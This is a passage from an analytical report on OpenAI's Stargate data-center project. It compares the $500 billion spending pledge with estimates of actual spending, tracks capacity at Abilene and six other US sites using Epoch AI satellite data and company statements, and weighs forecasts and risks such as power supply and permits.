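|---|---|---|
| The joint company's money | Almost nothing | About 0% |
| The seven US sites called Stargate | $60–100 billion | 26–43% |
| The seven sites' buildings plus all of Oracle's data-center spending | $120–160 billion | 51–68% |

Counting Microsoft's and Amazon's spending might close the gap, but OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether Microsoft is part of Stargate. Executives told Reuters in September 2025 that Stargate's projects wouldn't include Microsoft. Four months later, OpenAI listed a Microsoft campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, among its Stargate campuses. If any cloud company's spending can count once OpenAI rents from it, the pledge becomes much easier to meet, and meeting it would show little about what the original partners did. The seven-site count is the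 most sensible of the three because it allows for the change in structure while still tying the money to particular projects.

### Why the spending comes late

The sites can be on schedule even if spending is behind an even pace, because the most expensive parts go in last. Chips and networking make up about two-thirds of a data center's cost in Epoch AI's model. Reuters reported a similar split, with land, buildings and standard equipment accounting for about $15 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a new data center. If the builder of a $38 billion site with 1 GW of IT power spreads the $12 billion of construction evenly and buys the servers at the end, it will have spent only $6 billion, or 16%, by the halfway point.

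However, going from $60–100 billion to $500 billion by January 2029 would require later purchases of about $190–210 billion a year. That is more than half of the $344 billion that Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together expected to spend in 2025, and more than three times what Oracle spent on all its data centers in fiscal 2026.

The seven sites may cost less than the amount pledged. Even using Crusoe's construction costs instead of Epoch AI's, finishing all 9.6 GW would cost only about $380 billion. If the $50 billion data center reported by Reuters was a 1 GW site, the seven sites would cost $480 billion at that rate, which is closer to the pledge.

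## How much capacity has been built

All of Stargate's working capacity in the United States is in Abilene, Texas. Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings by September 2026, and they can draw about 0.9 GW of facility power, or about 9% of the partners' 10 GW target. The last two buildings would bring Abilene to about 1.2 GW, or 12% of the target. Just over two years remain before the January 2029 deadline.

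### Abilene, building by building

Crews began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, eight months before the White House event. Vertical construction of the first two buildings started that September, with thousands of people working around the clock. A year later Crusoe announced that both were operational, and this was the fastest build Cleanview had measured.

The second building may have opened later than that. W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) gives September 2025 for both buildings, with over 200 MW of IT capacity. But Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas*, which covered Altman's visit that month, describes one building as operating and the second as "nearly complete". Epoch AI still saw trucks and construction equipment beside the second building in late September, and it uses the December 24 completion date from a state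 filing. Its full timeline is below, with facility power added at 147 MW per building.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Facility power | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 0.15 GW | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 0.29 GW | State filing |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 0.59 GW | Assumption: a month after Oracle reported 200 MW |
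| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 0.88 GW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1.18 GW | Extrapolation from an earlier building |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) counts Abilene's 824 MW as current capacity, meaning power the site can already draw. It ranks Abilene third, behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW and xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

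Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI had to infer one. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had taken seven more months to open, so it added seven months to March. But its timeline now puts Building 3's opening in late May, eight months after September. Eight months from March 24 is late November, which better fits Oracle's description of the campus as "nearly complete" on November 20. The confirmed capacity is therefore 618 MW, though the actual capacity has probably reached 824 MW by now or will soon.

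The first two buildings at Abilene cover 980,000 square feet, or 490,000 each, close to the half a million Ellison described in January 2025. The campus has eight buildings, and Crusoe called the eighth the final one when it finished the frame in November 2025. That falls short if Ellison meant that Abilene would have ten buildings and grow to 20. If he meant 20 across all sites, the plans are big enough. Ten buildings are planned in neighboring Shackelford County and four in New Mexico, which would bring the total to 22, but only six to eight of those are finished.

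### The expansion that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's September 2025 list of sites included a possible 600 MW expansion near the Abilene campus. In March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped it. Oracle disputed the reports, but Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* points out that Oracle's first statements didn't address the expansion lease. Shortly afterwards, Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow clarified that the two companies were not going ahead with the lease, but that their 4.5 GW agreement remained on track. Oracle then posted again, saying that the coverage reflected "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how companies build and run data centers.

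Bloomberg had also reported that Meta was considering the space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. Microsoft eventually took it. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's adjacent site at 900 MW and says the expansion would have brought Abilene to 2.1 GW. The 600 MW and 900 MW figures may well describe the same plan, because 600 MW of IT power needs about 840 MW of facility power at a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.4.

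OpenAI moved the planned capacity from a campus with working buildings to sites where crews were still laying foundations or putting up steel. Its total plans didn't shrink, but the move makes the 2029 deadline harder to meet.

### How Epoch AI corrected its April estimate

Epoch AI estimates a building's power by counting the cooling units around it in satellite images. It estimates each unit's capacity from features such as its number of fans, using a regression on hundreds of cooling products. It then divides the total cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power. If the number of chips is known, Epoch AI can instead multiply it by the server power needed per chip, which is more reliable. For Abilene, it had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW.

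Epoch AI's estimate of about 105 MW of IT power per building was close to Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings, or 103 MW each. In April 2026, however, Epoch AI was mistaken about which buildings were running.

On April 17 Epoch AI published a survey of the Stargate sites that put Abilene at 0.6 GW, with four buildings operating. Five days later Oracle posted, "In Abilene, 200MW is already operational." That is the IT power of two buildings, or about 0.3 GW of facility power, so Epoch AI halved its estimate. It also moved its date for the 0.6 GW milestone from April 1 to late May, and its date for the opening of the last two buildings from July to November (*Changelog*, 2026). One paragraph of the corrected survey still describes four buildings as operational, beside the new 0.3 GW figure.

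The mistake was easy to make because Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in the March 24 image, and a regulatory filing listed Building 4 as due by then. The main sign that they weren't fully running was that fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Satellite images don't show whether the chips are installed and connected, so Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if the cooling or power equipment is missing. Companies also differ on when they call a site operational, some when it first draws power and others when its chips are online.

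The resolution of a forecasting question could easily have depended on when someone checked the data. If the question was whether Epoch AI would show at least 0.5 GW at Abilene by April 20, someone who checked that day would have resolved it YES. Someone who waited until April 23 would have seen 0.3 GW and might have resolved it NO.

In the fall, Epoch AI's data lagged behind Oracle's announcements. Oracle announced the 618 MW on September 10, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) shows the site rising from 421 MW to 618 MW only on October 28, then to 824 MW on November 1. The dataset therefore showed about half as much capacity on October 27 as it did five days later. A forecasting question resolved with this dataset needs a fixed date for reading the data and a rule about later corrections.

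### The other six sites

In its April survey, Epoch AI projected that the seven US sites would have over 9 GW of facility power by 2029, including 1.2 GW at Abilene.

| Site | Planned facility power | Planned IT power | Latest reported state | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 1,400 MW | September 2026: roofs on five of ten buildings | November 2028 |
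| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 1,750 MW | June 2026: structural work, no finished roofs | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 857 MW | March 2026: steel frame and part of a roof on the first building | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 902 MW | July 2026: two buildings about half roofed | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 988 MW | June 2026: formal groundbreaking | End of 2028 |
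| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Not estimated | April 2026: some cleared land | Unknown |

Shackelford County is the furthest along. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* shows crews apparently installing cooling equipment at three buildings on September 4 and laying foundations for two more. The developer, Vantage, has promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, but the tenant will still have to fit it out. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) adds six months to the construction dates in state filings and forecasts that the first building will be fully operational in August 2027.

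SynMax, a second firm that analyzes satellite images, was less optimistic about the Shackelford site. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* cites it as an example of a project behind schedule, although the companies deny any delays. The article gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the entire 1.4 GW project, but Vantage's date was for the first building only, so the delay is probably smaller than the article implies.

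Four of the sites have an expected completion date of December 31, 2028, three weeks before the deadline. The dates for three of them already allow for delays. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) estimates a date around January 2028 from earlier projects, then adds a year because delays are more common than speedups. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) adds a year to a date in a stormwater permit. *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* (2026) bases its date on the utility DTE Energy, which is due to supply full power in December 2027 but can take a year longer. *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* (2026) takes its date from an environmental filing, with no allowance for delays.

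Abilene took 29 months to go from cleared land to an estimated 824 MW of IT power, an average of about 28 MW a month. To finish by the dates in the table, Milam County, Port Washington and Saline Township need to add 22 to 27 MW a month. That is slightly less than Abilene's average, so their schedules are plausible judging by Abilene. The two biggest sites, Shackelford County and New Mexico, have to be built considerably faster, at 36 and 45 MW a month.

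OpenAI's own dates for the SoftBank sites were much earlier. In September 2025 it said Milam County and Lordstown could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027, and that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. By April 2026 Epoch AI could see no large-scale data-center construction at Lordstown. The site is mainly a factory for servers and other equipment, run by SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn.

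The first 800 MW of the SB Energy campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 would bring the total to just over 10 GW if every site finished on time. One serious delay at a large site would leave the total short of the target.

### Power, permits and local opposition

The most likely serious delay is in New Mexico, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the planned capacity. The campus, also called Project Jupiter, is to run on up to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells. Cleanview calculates that the fuel-cell installation will be 2,400 times larger than the office-park project Bloom features on its website. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state twice refused the route of the project's gas pipeline, and the pipeline has been delayed to February 2027.

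In September Oracle sent the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, a force majeure notice. This invokes a contract clause that excuses a company from obligations it can't meet because of events beyond its control. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) attributes the notice to delays in securing power. According to the Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, Oracle wants protection from paying rent if the planned 2028 launch slips, and says it isn't leaving the project.

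The notice shows that Oracle considers a delay likely enough to prepare for. Epoch AI's November ranking still gives 2028 for the site, but its detailed page on the site dates from July, before the pipeline news and the notice. The six sites outside New Mexico total a little over 7 GW.

Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation, by Cleanview's count, to save time, because a grid connection can take years. At least three of the seven sites plan to use gas on site. The weakness of this approach, as New Mexico shows, is that a private plant needs its own fuel supply and permits.

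Texas has also imposed a moratorium on approving data centers. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* predicts little effect on projects already under construction, which include all three Texas Stargate sites. Vantage had already filed plans for all ten Shackelford buildings with the state's licensing department. The moratorium is a bigger threat to any new Texas site OpenAI might want to replace a late one.

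Local opponents have had mixed results. Lordstown banned future data centers, but its site is the smallest of the seven. In Michigan, a resident commented under Epoch AI's survey that their group was still fighting the Saline Township campus "tooth and nail". Construction went ahead anyway, and Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reported in June that about 700 union tradespeople would work on the 250-acre campus.

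### Forecasts of capacity

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates in *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* that about 2.2 GW will be in operation at the end of 2027. It starts with 1.2 GW at Abilene and adds 0.2 to 0.5 GW each from Shackelford and Milam counties. The United Arab Emirates could add another 0.2 to 1 GW and Argentina 0.1 GW. These add up to 1.9 to 3.3 GW. FutureSearch's estimate is toward the low end because of shortages of equipment and electricians, and reports that 40% to 50% of the US data centers planned for 2026 face delays.

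An incorrect date also lowers FutureSearch's estimate. FutureSearch dates the announcement of five US sites to May 2026, which leaves 19 months until the end of 2027, barely enough for a construction cycle of 18 to 36 months. OpenAI announced the sites in September 2025, and crews had begun clearing land at Shackelford that August, which gives that site 29 months.

The forecast may still be about right. Epoch AI expects three Shackelford buildings to be running by late November 2027, with a combined facility power of about 0.6 GW. Adding Abilene brings the total to 1.8 GW, and some capacity in Milam County and the Emirates could raise it to 2.2 GW. The total would be much higher if the question counted everything OpenAI rents from Microsoft and CoreWeave, but FutureSearch considers it ambiguous whether that capacity counts.

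The forecast covers the whole world, so it overstates progress toward the US claim. The projects in the United Kingdom and Norway that OpenAI has paused or canceled don't count against that claim, because the January 2025 pledge was for infrastructure in the United States and neither project was among the seven sites totaling 9 GW. At most, they are weak evidence that OpenAI will abandon plans that no longer suit it, and the Abilene expansion is better evidence of that.

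If about 1.8 GW is running in the United States at the end of 2027, the seven sites will have to add around 7.5 GW in 2028 to meet Epoch AI's projection. That is more than six times the capacity of the Abilene site. It could be possible because different developers are building the sites at the same time, but the schedule leaves little time to recover from problems that appear late.

Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) is a forecasting question that will be resolved directly from Epoch AI's data. It covers the largest US data center planned for completion by the end of 2030, whoever owns it, so it does not measure Stargate's chance of success. When the question opened in December 2025, each of the six possible answers stood at 16.67%, an even split that provides no forecast. The largest planned site at the time was Microsoft's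 Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 3,328 MW.

By November 2026 Epoch AI listed Fairwater at 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2,700 MW of facility power using the ratio Epoch AI usually applies to the largest cloud companies. With either figure, the lowest answer, "Less than 3,000 MW", would be correct unless Epoch AI adds a bigger site before December 18. SB Energy's 10 GW campus is an obvious candidate, but Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

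Even with these complications, capacity is much easier to determine than spending. Anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a building, builders have to file permits, and Oracle tells its investors how many megawatts it has delivered. There is no comparable public record of what Oracle, SB Energy and the other developers have paid for Stargate. The high estimate of Abilene's capacity, 824 MW, is a third above the confirmed 618 MW, and the gap will close when the last two buildings open. The high estimate of spending at the seven sites, $100 billion, is two-thirds above the low estimate of $60 billion, and the companies may never publish the accounts that would narrow that gap.
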